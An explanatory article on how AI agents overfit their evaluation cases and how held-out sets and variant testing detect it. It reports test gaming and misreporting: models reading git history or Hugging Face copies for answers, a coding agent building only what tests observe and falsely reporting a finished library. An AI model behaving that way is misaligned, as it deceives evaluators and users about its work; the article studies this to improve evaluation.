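# Overfitting of AI agents to their evaluation cases, and how testing on variants detects it

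## Agents, fixed test sets and overfitting

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. Developers usually judge an agent by running it on a fixed set of test cases and counting the runs that end correctly. An agent overfits when its success depends on features of those cases and does not carry over to other cases of the same task. Such an agent can score well on its test and still fail when a customer rewords a request, leaves out a necessary fact or brings a case at the edge of a rule. Testers look for overfitting by running the agent on variants, which are copies of test cases that each have one stated change and a stated correct outcome.

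The idea of overfitting is much older than language models. In statistics and machine learning, a model overfits when it reproduces chance features of its training data along with the intended pattern. A developer can also overfit an agent to a test without training anything, by editing the agent's instructions and code.

### The parts of an evaluation

For example, a customer-service agent might handle refunds for an online shop that allows them within 30 days of delivery if the item is unopened. In one test case, a customer asks for a refund on an unopened $80 order that arrived 12 days ago. The correct end state is a single $80 refund to the original card. A base case is an original test case, like this one, from which testers make variants.

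The task is the customer's request and the criterion for success. The environment is what the agent can read or change: a database of orders and payments, the policy text, and the systems behind the tools that look up an order or issue a refund. The scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts and tools, keeps its memory and applies rules for retrying. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, determines whether a run succeeded. The success rate is the share of runs that succeeded. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, testers often run each case several times.

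Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that an agent's score measures the model and the scaffold working together. It also defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the environment, regardless of what the agent writes at the end. For example, the refund agent can tell the customer that her $80 is on its way without having called the refund tool.

The closest published counterpart to the refund agent is in *τ-bench* by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), a benchmark (a public test set with its own grader) for customer service. Its retail half has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, a written policy, and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. The researchers revised each instruction until only one final database state was correct under the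 policy. The grader gives a score of 0 or 1 for whether the final database matches that state and another for whether the agent told the customer everything it had to, then multiplies the two. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can get a full score while breaking the policy, for example by issuing a return without asking for confirmation.

*τ²-bench*, the successor, has a case very similar to the one above. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a trace of it, in which a customer wanted to return a $989.70 tablet and have the money refunded to a Mastercard. The policy permits a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file, and the customer had paid with a gift card. The agent offered to refund the Mastercard anyway. A reader could not have told from the wording of the offer that it was wrong, but a separate rule-checking layer redirected the refund.

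### What counts as overfitting

A test set stands in for something larger, here every refund request that the shop's policy could cover. Let p(x) be the probability that the agent succeeds on case x. Write S(test) for the average of p(x) over the test cases, and S(range) for its average over the whole range of cases that the task implies, each weighted by how often it comes up. The amount of overfitting is then

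S(test) − S(range).

If the refund agent succeeds on 96% of runs on its forty test cases and would succeed on 71% of runs across all refund requests, the difference is 25 percentage points. Testers can't observe the second rate, S(range), directly, so they estimate it from cases that neither the agent nor its developers have already worked with. The difference measures overfitting only if the forty cases are about as hard as the rest. If their author happened to pick easy ones, the same difference can appear without any overfitting.

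A definition by mechanism is more useful for someone inspecting an agent's code. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) count a part of a scaffold as overfitting when it raises the score by exploiting a pattern specific to the benchmark instead of improving the agent's general ability to do the task. For example, a line telling the refund agent to approve any request that mentions headphones would count as overfitting if the headphones case in the test set deserves a refund.

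Brittleness differs from overfitting. A brittle agent is sensitive to small changes in the input, whether or not it has met the test cases before. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the opposite quality robustness, and distinguishes it from consistency, which concerns repeated runs on an identical input. A refund agent that fails whenever a customer writes "the 3rd" instead of a full date is brittle. If it fails equally often on old cases and new ones, S(test) and S(range) are the same and it has not overfitted. An agent can also overfit without being brittle. If it has learned "$80 to the card" as the answer to this customer's request, it will give that answer however she phrases it, and will go wrong only when the order cost $60.

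A faulty grader can produce a misleading score even when the agent does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a trivial agent that returns empty responses on the airline half of *τ-bench*. It passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because some tasks involve a request that the policy forbids, and the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged. The refund test would have the same flaw if it included a request on day 45 and the grader checked only that no refund went out. Zhu and colleagues distinguish task validity, which requires that a task be solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested, from outcome validity, which requires that a positive grade mean real success. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome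 validity.

Grading errors also push scores down. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after its staff fixed the bugs and switched to a less constrained scaffold. Because both changes were made before the second score, the figures do not show how much each contributed.

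An agent may also simply lack ability, in which case it fails on the test cases and everywhere else. In 2024 an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded on about 35% of the *τ-bench* airline tasks, and its failures on the other 65% can be explained without overfitting. But overfitting can hide a lack of ability. In one experiment by Ding and colleagues, an automatic procedure rewrote the scaffold around a very small model, of 0.8 billion parameters, for ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores. Success on the tasks used for tuning rose from 0 to 100%, but the new scaffold never called the model. It had become a 503-line program with a built-in table of where 47 kinds of object usually are and fixed recipes such as "cool: use the fridge".

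### Why agents are more exposed than single-answer models

Agent test sets are small, mainly because each case is expensive to run. In 2024 the makers of one coding agent capped its spending at $4 a task. At that limit, one run through the more than 2,000 tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, could cost over $8,000. *τ-bench* has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 cases drawn from real failures, which is sensible for finding faults early in development but provides very few cases for measuring how well an agent generalizes. In a set of 50, each case is worth two percentage points, so a developer who patches five failing cases one by one gains ten points and may have improved nothing else. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Agents That Matter*, a paper from Princeton University, that a lookup table could in principle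 score 100% on many agent benchmarks. They consider this a much more serious problem than contamination, the presence of test cases or their answers in a model's training data, because a developer can program knowledge of the test directly into the agent.

Unlike a model that gives a single answer, an agent also works through a long chain of steps, and one early error can spoil the result. To settle the $80 request, the refund agent has to find the right order, read the delivery date, count the days, establish that the item is unopened, pick the payment method, call the refund tool once and report back. If it mistakes the order date for the delivery date, it can do every later step correctly and still wrongly refuse the refund. Suppose a run has ten steps and the agent never corrects an error. About 90% of runs succeed if each step is 99% reliable, but only about 60% succeed if each step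 is 95% reliable. An agent that is four points more reliable per step on familiar cases would therefore score about thirty points higher on them. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which reduces the effect.

An agent's developer can change its scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control flow around the model) after every look at the results, whereas someone who tests a bare model on a list of questions can adjust little besides the prompt. These choices affect the score a good deal. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, compared 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks and found that predictions of an agent's absolute score became less accurate when the scaffold changed, although the ranking of agents held up. Much of the adjusting is now automatic. One model reads the records of failed runs and proposes edits to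 the scaffold, and the procedure keeps the version that scores best. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) warns that, given enough search on a fixed, finite test set, such a procedure can find a version that scores higher there but is no better, or is worse, on other tasks.

The share of the gain from tuning that is due to overfitting varies widely between benchmarks. Ding and colleagues switched off the benchmark-specific parts they could find in tuned scaffolds and measured the score again. Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning method with a statistically significant gain, an average of 54% of the gain disappeared. They treat that as a lower bound because they will have missed some of these parts. On ALFWorld, nearly all of the gain from one tuning method was due to overfitting. They found hardly any overfitting on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of the software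 bugs. A plausible reason is that real bugs share fewer regularities for a scaffold to exploit than ALFWorld's machine-generated chores do.

### Held-out sets, and the agent benchmarks that lacked them

Machine learning researchers typically guard against overfitting by dividing their data before they start. They develop the model on one part and keep the other, the held-out set, for the final test. The held-out cases correspond to S(range) in the definition above. Dividing the data is simple for a spam filter, because it has one job and any unseen batch of messages will do. The limits of an agent's job are less clear, so the developer has to decide how much the held-out cases should differ from the development cases.

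Kapoor and colleagues proposed in July 2024 that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out set should differ from what its makers worked with. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and counted how many had a suitable held-out set, including those whose developers had only said they intended to create one. The refund examples in the table are added here for illustration.

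| Level of generality | What to hold out | For a refund agent, for example | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed distribution of cases | More cases of the same kind | Other orders under the same policy | 1 of 1 |
| One task, under changing conditions | Cases from outside that distribution | Orders after the shop changes its database layout | 3 of 6 |
| A whole domain | Whole tasks | Exchanges and address changes | 1 of 8 |
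| Any domain | Whole domains | Work outside customer service | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks qualified, and seven had neither a held-out set nor any sign that one was planned. Kapoor and colleagues showed the consequence on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. STeP, then the top agent, scored 35.8%, over ten percentage points ahead of the next. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For instance, STeP appended "/user/" and a user's name to the web address to reach their profile on the Reddit copy, which would fail if the site changed its address format. Kapoor and colleagues noted that STeP's developers had set out to solve tasks known in advance, so the design was reasonable for their purpose. But the leaderboard could mislead anyone who used it to predict how the agent would do on the live web.

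Those counts describe the benchmarks of early 2024, and even the journal version that Kapoor and colleagues published in May 2025 is more than a year old. Some newer test sets have the separation built in. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which measures how well models improve other agents' scaffolds, has fixed, non-overlapping development, validation and test parts, and its software blocks access to the test part during tuning. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) uses a kind of separation listed higher in the table, by also testing its scaffold on five benchmarks not used in the first stage of tuning.

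Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found that prominent work on automatic scaffold tuning still used the same benchmark for feedback and for final results. They divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, into 45 for tuning, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 held out. Averaged over three models, the success rate on the held-out tasks was 63.2% both before and after tuning. They interpreted this as severe overfitting, but their figures don't support such a strong conclusion. When they tuned and tested on all 89 tasks, the average success rate of a single attempt rose by only about two points, so there was little improvement that could have failed to carry over to held-out tasks.

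In other cases, the gains from tuning have partly carried over to new tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a scaffold that was tuned with GPT-5.4 and then used unchanged with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compared with a bare starting scaffold, it raised success by 8.0 points on the tasks used for tuning and by 3.4 points on held-out tasks. A developer who measured only the tuning tasks would have overestimated the gain on new tasks by more than a factor of two.

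## How an agent comes to fit its test cases

An agent can come to overfit its test cases in four ways. Its developers may tune the scaffold on the same cases they later use to evaluate it. The model may have seen the cases in its training data, or the agent may find the answers during the test. An agent that can run the tests itself may also build only what they check. An evaluator who sees a suspiciously high score has to consider all four, because each leaves different traces. Blocking internet access stops an agent from looking up an answer, but not from using one the model has memorized.

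### Test cases in the training data

Developers train language models on very large collections of public text and code. If a test set was public when they gathered this material, or if it was built from public material, the model may have learned some of the answers. It can then succeed on those cases by recall, which won't help it with new ones. Suppose the refund agent's makers posted their forty cases online with the correct end states. A later model might associate the customer and her unopened order with an $80 refund, and issue it without checking the delivery date.

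Models are especially likely to have seen SWE-bench tasks before, because the tasks come from bugs that developers had already reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The bug reports, the fixes and often the release notes were public before the benchmark existed. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection it had published in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Many of the tests are faulty, which makes scores too low, and models have seen some of the problems before, which makes scores too high.

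To check the tests, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a specific implementation detail and so rejected correct fixes. For example, one test imported `get_annotation`, a function name that appears nowhere in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description did not specify. The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which were hard for o3. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks outside its sample.

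To find out whether models had seen the problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the task description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. In the cases that looked worst, a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than the task's identifier, wrote out the description and the new pattern for validating usernames. OpenAI published these as examples and did not say how many tasks they represent, so the audit shows that models have seen some of the benchmark but not how many points this adds to their scores.

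A faulty test that requires a detail missing from the bug report is close to impossible for an agent that works only from that report, but a model that has memorized the official fix can pass it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly mention. The model's reasoning included the parameter and a guess that it was introduced in Django 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of Django's release notes. A human specialist might know those too, so the example is weaker evidence of prior exposure than a fix copied word for word.

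An evaluator can look for the same sign in any test by checking whether the agent gets a detail right that it could not have worked out from the request, its tools or general knowledge. Suppose the expected answer in a faulty refund case includes a goodwill credit of $12.50 that neither the policy nor the database mentions. An agent that issues exactly $12.50 has almost certainly seen the answer before. Newly written and altered cases test for memorization more directly.

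Some developers now publish warnings about memorization with their own scores. Ganhotra (2026) cites two examples in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. OpenAI noted evidence of memorization beside a coding score in its launch announcement for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic reported in its release of Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorization screens flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra also cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older sets of programming exercises. Models did far better on the exercises that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Part of that gap may exist because exercises of a very common type are probably also easier.

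A model can also gain an advantage without having seen the test cases. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids, and it keeps its official test puzzles private. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could get around this. The developer asks a model to invent and solve more puzzles of the same type, checks the solutions automatically, and trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. With millions of such puzzles in training, a new private puzzle is likely to resemble one of them. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with its first two puzzle sets, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning by Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colors, yet the model wrote of "Green (3)" and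 "Magenta (6)", which is the correct color code. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but not that it had seen private puzzles, because the public ones use the same color code.

The refund agent would have the same advantage if its developer trained it on thousands of synthetic conversations from the program that also generated the test cases. It would learn patterns in that program's output, such as the customer always stating the delivery date in the first message. Comparing the test cases with the training conversations would reveal no duplicates.

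### Answers looked up during the run

An agent with a search tool or access to files can find an answer that its model never learned. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, tested agents that use web search on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test set with the correct answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents often acknowledged this in their written reasoning. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%.

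Even a fall of 15 percentage points on 3% of the questions would lower the total score by less than half a point. Han and colleagues accept that 3% may matter only for the hardest benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where a change of 1% can reorder the ranking. Further experiments suggested that Hugging Face might not be the only source of answers, so blocking it alone may not be enough.

A coding benchmark built from real bugs has a published solution for every task, and the agent may even find that solution on its own disk. Programmers usually store a project with git, a version-control program that records every change. If the testers give the agent a copy that still contains the changes made after the bug report, the official fix is among them.

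SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, illustrates the problem. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's page *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI noted in a later audit that scores on that part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July because about 30% of the public tasks were broken. To the extent that the broken tasks' tests reject correct fixes, a score well above 70% is a reason to look for leaked answers.

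In July 2026, the technology site Geeky Gadgets reported that Claude Opus 4.8's score on a coding benchmark fell 14% under stricter conditions such as limited internet access. The original study is by Naman Jain at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the stricter runs also sealed the git history, so the internet restriction alone does not account for the decline. According to gmagazine's summary, the score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a drop of 14.1 percentage points, or 16% of the original score.

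Jain also had an agent read the records of the runs, and it classified 63% of the successful Opus 4.8 runs as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Closing the sources lowered the score by only 14 points, to 73%, because an agent may retrieve an answer it doesn't need. By that classification, retrieval accounted for about 55 points of the original 87.1% success rate, and the agent's own work for the other 32. Assuming that the agent kept those 32 points with the sources closed, it also solved about three quarters of the tasks for which it had previously retrieved the fix, though some of those solutions may have come from memory. The share of runs that looked up an answer is therefore a poor estimate of how far the score is inflated, and testers have to rerun the cases with the sources closed. Such a rerun is also biased, because an agent without internet access loses documentation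 that a programmer could legitimately consult.

Newer models retrieved fixes more often than older ones in Cursor's study, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall, at 20.7 points. One explanation is that training can reward retrieving fixes. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Poolside, a company that trains coding models, describes a case involving one of its own models. The model was being trained by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards successful attempts and so makes similar behavior more likely. Over a weekend, its score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20%, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. Staff became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not moved, and they found that it had been searching the git history for the reference solutions.

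A sudden gain on only one benchmark is therefore worth investigating. The agent's logs are usually enough to explain it because they record every search and file access, but the evaluator still has to decide which lookups are legitimate. A refund agent has good reason to read a customer's earlier support tickets. But if one of the tickets in the test database is left over from a previous test run and reads "refunded $80 to card", the agent is copying the answer. The evaluator can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the same information would be available for a new customer with a new request.

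### Tuning against the test set

A developer can inflate a score by tuning even without writing anything specific to the test. Suppose she drafts twenty prompts for the refund agent, all equally good, with a true success rate of 60%. She runs each prompt once on 50 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. The standard deviation of a single score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069,

or 6.9 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the winning prompt is therefore about 60 + 1.87 × 6.9, or 73%, although it will still succeed on only 60% of new requests. With a hundred prompts the expected best score would be about 77%. With twenty prompts and 500 cases it would be only 64%.

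This calculation treats the results as independent, as if every prompt had its own random sample of cases. But all twenty prompts run on the same 50 cases, and some cases are easy or hard whatever the prompt. If every prompt succeeds 90% of the time on 25 of the cases and 30% of the time on the other 25, the average is still 60%, but the standard deviation between prompts falls to 5.5 points and the expected best score to about 70%. If every prompt always succeeded on the same 30 cases and always failed on the other 20, all of them would score exactly 60%, and choosing the best one would not inflate the score.

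Running each prompt several times reduces only the effect of luck in individual runs. Prompts can also differ in which cases they handle well. In an extreme case, each prompt might always succeed on 60% of all possible refund requests and always fail on the rest, with a different 60% for each prompt. The winner would then be the prompt that happened to succeed on the most of the 50 test cases. Its expected score would again be 73%, and it would get the same score every time the developer reran those cases. This is overfitting in the sense defined earlier, because S(test) is higher than S(range). A prompt that won through lucky runs has no such difference, and its score would fall back toward 60% if the developer repeated the same test.

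An evaluator therefore needs to know how many versions the developer tried, on how many cases, and whether the developer used the reported score to choose among them. The same arithmetic applies when a developer saves a model at twenty points during training and keeps the version that scores best.

Developers usually tailor the scaffold to the failures they see. While preparing ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, the ARC Prize Foundation tested whether scaffolds tailored to some games work on others. It hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tried the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. Without a scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on both a variant of a game called TR87 and another game, BP35. With a scaffold built by a team from Duke University, it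 scored 97.1% on the TR87 variant but still 0.0% on BP35.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that such scaffolds' performance on games their builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. The two examples do not fully support that conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the paper lists as targets, so the Duke scaffold apparently carried over very well to one unfamiliar game and not at all to another. The safer conclusion is that a high score on some games was little help in predicting the score on the next.

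The paper also distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting occurs when someone uses knowledge of particular public games to prepare an agent and then tests it on those games. To show how far this can go, the Foundation released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from human players. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when someone prepares an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on many imitations of them. The Foundation objects to both because it wants to measure general intelligence. A shop that buys a refund agent would object only to task-specific overfitting, because it wants an agent prepared for refund requests, as long as the preparation works for all of them.

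### Coding agents that build and tune other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents built or tuned by a coding agent perform on new cases. The benchmark has 25 tasks of three kinds. In each task, the coding agent, called the builder, receives a written requirement and a few visible cases. It can submit versions of its work and get scores and feedback on the visible cases. At the end, the researchers freeze the delivered agent and run it on held-out cases.

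| Kind of task | What the builder starts with | Tasks | Visible cases per task | Held-out cases per task | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | An empty workspace | 10 | 2 | 6 | A model, using a rubric |
| Editing | The code of an existing agent | 10 | 2 | 6 | A model, using a rubric |
| Optimization | A working agent for an existing benchmark | 5 | 10 to 50 | 25 to 100 | The benchmark's own grader |

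In the main experiment, five models each attempted all 25 tasks once. Eleven Creation runs finished development with scores of at least 90 out of 100, but the agents they produced averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

The cause is clear in one of these runs. The model Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that answers business questions from a database. It wrote a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. The script looked for phrases from the two visible requests, such as "recognized net sales", and ran database queries written for those requests, with the dates already filled in. Its average score on the visible cases rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96. It failed all six runs on the held-out cases, five of which stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None". Qwen3.6 had already been told in the last round of feedback that one page of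 the script's output switched between fixed texts instead of using the query results.

Across all the Creation runs, though, the gap between 90 and 9.9 reflects other failures as well as overfitting. The researchers designed the held-out cases to test parts of the requirement that the two visible cases leave out. For a tool that translates scientific papers, the visible cases included a translation into Chinese with one scanned page, while a held-out case asked for Japanese and had a paragraph that ran across two pages. A builder that never dealt with such paragraphs may have done incomplete work without fitting anything to the visible cases. Of the 270 recorded held-out runs, 58.1% failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program exited with an error or ran out of time. Some of those errors came from overfitting, as with Qwen3.6, but others came from mistakes such as trying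 to install software in a folder where the rules forbade it.

The gap between visible and held-out scores persisted with more time. In a separate experiment with another model as builder, Wang and colleagues rebuilt all ten Creation tasks with two and a half times as long for each case. No run reached the limit, yet the last visible score exceeded the held-out score on every task, with averages of 70.3 and 31.5. Removing the visible cases lowered scores on the translation task. All three agents built without any visible case scored zero, while those built with two averaged 34.3 and those built with four did no better.

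The Optimization tasks give cleaner evidence. Their visible and held-out cases come from the same pool, so neither set should test requirements that the other omits. The builder starts with an agent that already runs, and the researchers compare the chosen version with that starting agent on the same held-out cases. On average, the chosen version scored 13.1 points higher than the starting agent on the visible cases but only 1.8 points higher on the held-out ones. In nine of the 25 runs, it scored higher than the starting agent on the visible cases but lower on the held-out ones.

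Case-specific code explains only part of the 11.3-point gap. The protocol keeps whichever of up to five versions has the highest visible score, so the selection effect applies here too. If the results were independent, the best of five versions that each had a true success rate of 60% would score about 13 points too high on 20 cases. Because the versions share cases, the true figure is smaller, but selection could still account for a good part of the gap. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that selection contributes. In 19 of the runs, the chosen version led the runner-up by at most one solved case.

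When the researchers examined the candidates' code, they found direct evidence of overfitting in 14 of the 25 runs, where some candidates were specialized to the visible types of task. The clearest examples are from PinchBench, a set of office tasks such as summarizing a meeting, analyzing a log file or working with a spreadsheet. Two DeepSeek models, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, wrote separate instructions for each type of task they could see, and added rules that picked the instructions by keywords in the request. V4-Flash gained 8.1 points on the visible cases and lost 15.2 on the held-out ones, while V4-Pro gained 59.4 and lost 15.1.

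A keyword rule like this does harm because it also fires on requests it does not suit. If the refund agent's visible cases included three about damaged goods, a builder might send every message containing the word "broken" to the instructions for damaged goods. The agent would then wrongly apply those instructions to a customer who writes that her old kettle is broken and that she'd like to return the unopened toaster she bought by mistake.

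V4-Flash's own notes show that the damage had begun on the visible cases. In its second round, the average rose from 72.8 to 76.5, but the score fell from 97 to 0 for summarizing a meeting and from 99 to 5 for a spreadsheet task. Later rounds scored lower overall, so the protocol kept the second. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement. They would have found the problem without any new test by checking each case separately and searching the scaffold for keywords and names that also occur in the test cases.

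The individual results are noisy. Across five runs of PinchBench's starting agent, the score had a standard deviation of 20.8 points. V4-Pro did worse on 20 PinchBench cases and better on 6, and a simple statistical test comparing those two counts suggests that chance would not readily produce such a decline. V4-Flash did worse on 17 cases and better on 7, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

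Tuning on visible cases can also improve results on unseen ones. In a BrowseComp task, which tests web research, V4-Flash first scored zero on all 50 visible cases. It found that its new version no longer sent an authorization header that the search service required, restored the header and revised its research instructions. Success on the held-out cases rose from 18% for the starting agent to 46% for the final version. The missing header affected every request, so restoring it helped on the held-out cases too.

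### Working to tests that the agent can see

An agent can also fit its work to the tests during a single task. Coding agents can often run a set of tests as they work, and they treat passing all of them as the sign that they have finished. The tests may all be correct and still leave out something the user asked for.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub's Copilot coding agent a working data table, a web page component that shows rows and columns. They told the agent to rebuild it in a different web framework, Angular, as a reusable library (code that other programs can call). They explicitly told it not to produce a one-off demonstration. They judged the result with 222 hidden tests, each of which compares one behavior of the new table with the original. A table can be tested only when a page displays it, so the tests run on a demo page that is supposed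 to use the library.

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not the test code, and its instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it could run the tests, and the instructions left out that warning. Two models each made three attempts in every condition, for a total of 18 runs. The researchers then read the delivered code to see whether four table functions (selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard) were really in the library.

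| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed in each run, out of 222 | Runs in which the demo page bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Available, with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Available, with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Available, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
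| Available, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agent delivered real but incomplete libraries. With them, it scored almost perfectly, but in seven of the twelve runs it had written at least one of the four functions directly into the demo page, and the library's version was missing or unused. The run that scored 161 fits the pattern because the agent never used the tests it had, and it delivered a real library.

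To confirm what they had read in the code, Ma and colleagues replaced the relevant library code with code that does nothing and reran the tests. One GPT-5.5 run had passed all 29 column-resizing tests, and it still passed them all with the library code disabled, because the demo page was using its own copy. A Claude run that had also passed every test failed 12 of the 29 after the same change, as expected when a page depends on the library. In all twelve cases where the code review had found an unused library function, disabling it did not change the test results.

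The agent's own records showed other signs of fitting to the tests. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". The final report of another GPT-5.5 run described a finished set of table components and 222 passed tests (the researchers counted 221), but the run had delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library. Even when Claude built a working library with access to the tests, it left out things that no test checked. All three of its runs without access included the file needed to publish the library, along with tests that Claude had written, while none of its six runs with access did.

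Ma and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting to a false target. A test sets a false target when passing it requires something other than a correct solution, like the SWE-bench test that required the function name `get_annotation`. An agent that fits such a test moves away from the right answer. The 222 tests did not have this fault, because any correct table would pass all of them, and the original did. The agent could not read the tests' code, so it had no leaked answers to copy, and the table on the demo page did sort and resize. The score accurately measured the behavior the tests covered, but the user had asked for a library, and the tests did not require one.

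Correcting the tests would not have helped, because none of them was wrong. The consequences, though, are close to those of overfitting as defined earlier. Success depended on one demo page, and a programmer trying to use the library on another page would have found it missing or untested. The study covers one product, two models and one task, and leaves open how common the behavior is.

A refund team could run into the same problem. Suppose it asks a coding agent for a module of refund rules that the chat assistant, the website and the phone system can all use, but supplies tests that go only through the chat assistant. The coding agent might write the 30-day limit into the chat assistant and leave the module empty. Reworded requests and new orders sent through the chat would not expose this, because the rule works there. The team would discover it by sending a request through the website,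 or by disabling the module and seeing that every test still passes.

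## Planning variants and checking that they are valid

A tester can find many of these problems by making variants of the test cases and running the agent again. A failure on a variant is informative only if the variant differs from its base case in one stated way and the tester wrote down the correct outcome before the run. Suppose a variant of the $80 refund case rewords the request and also moves the delivery date. If the agent fails, the tester can't tell which change caused the failure. If she works out the correct outcome only after reading the agent's reply, she may accept a reply that is plausible but wrong.

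Making one change to a case means changing one fact everywhere it appears. The delivery date of the $80 order may be in the order record, the carrier's tracking data and the customer's message. To make the delivery 31 days old, the tester has to change all three. If she changes only the database and the customer still writes that the parcel came 12 days ago, the variant tests how the agent handles a false statement instead.

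### Metamorphic testing

The practice of stating in advance how a change should affect the result comes from metamorphic testing, a method for checking software when no answer key exists. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers usually did nothing more with a test case once the program passed it. They proposed building new cases from the passed ones to find errors the originals had missed.

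One of their examples is a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, a faulty version correctly finds 25 at position 6. But it skips one number every time it moves to the upper half, so it reports that 18 and 40, the neighbors of 25, are not in the list.

Anyone can see the right answers in that example, but the method is more valuable when a single answer is hard to check. For instance, it is difficult to verify that a program has found the shortest route between two points on a large map. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives two different distances, a tester knows it is wrong without knowing the true distance.

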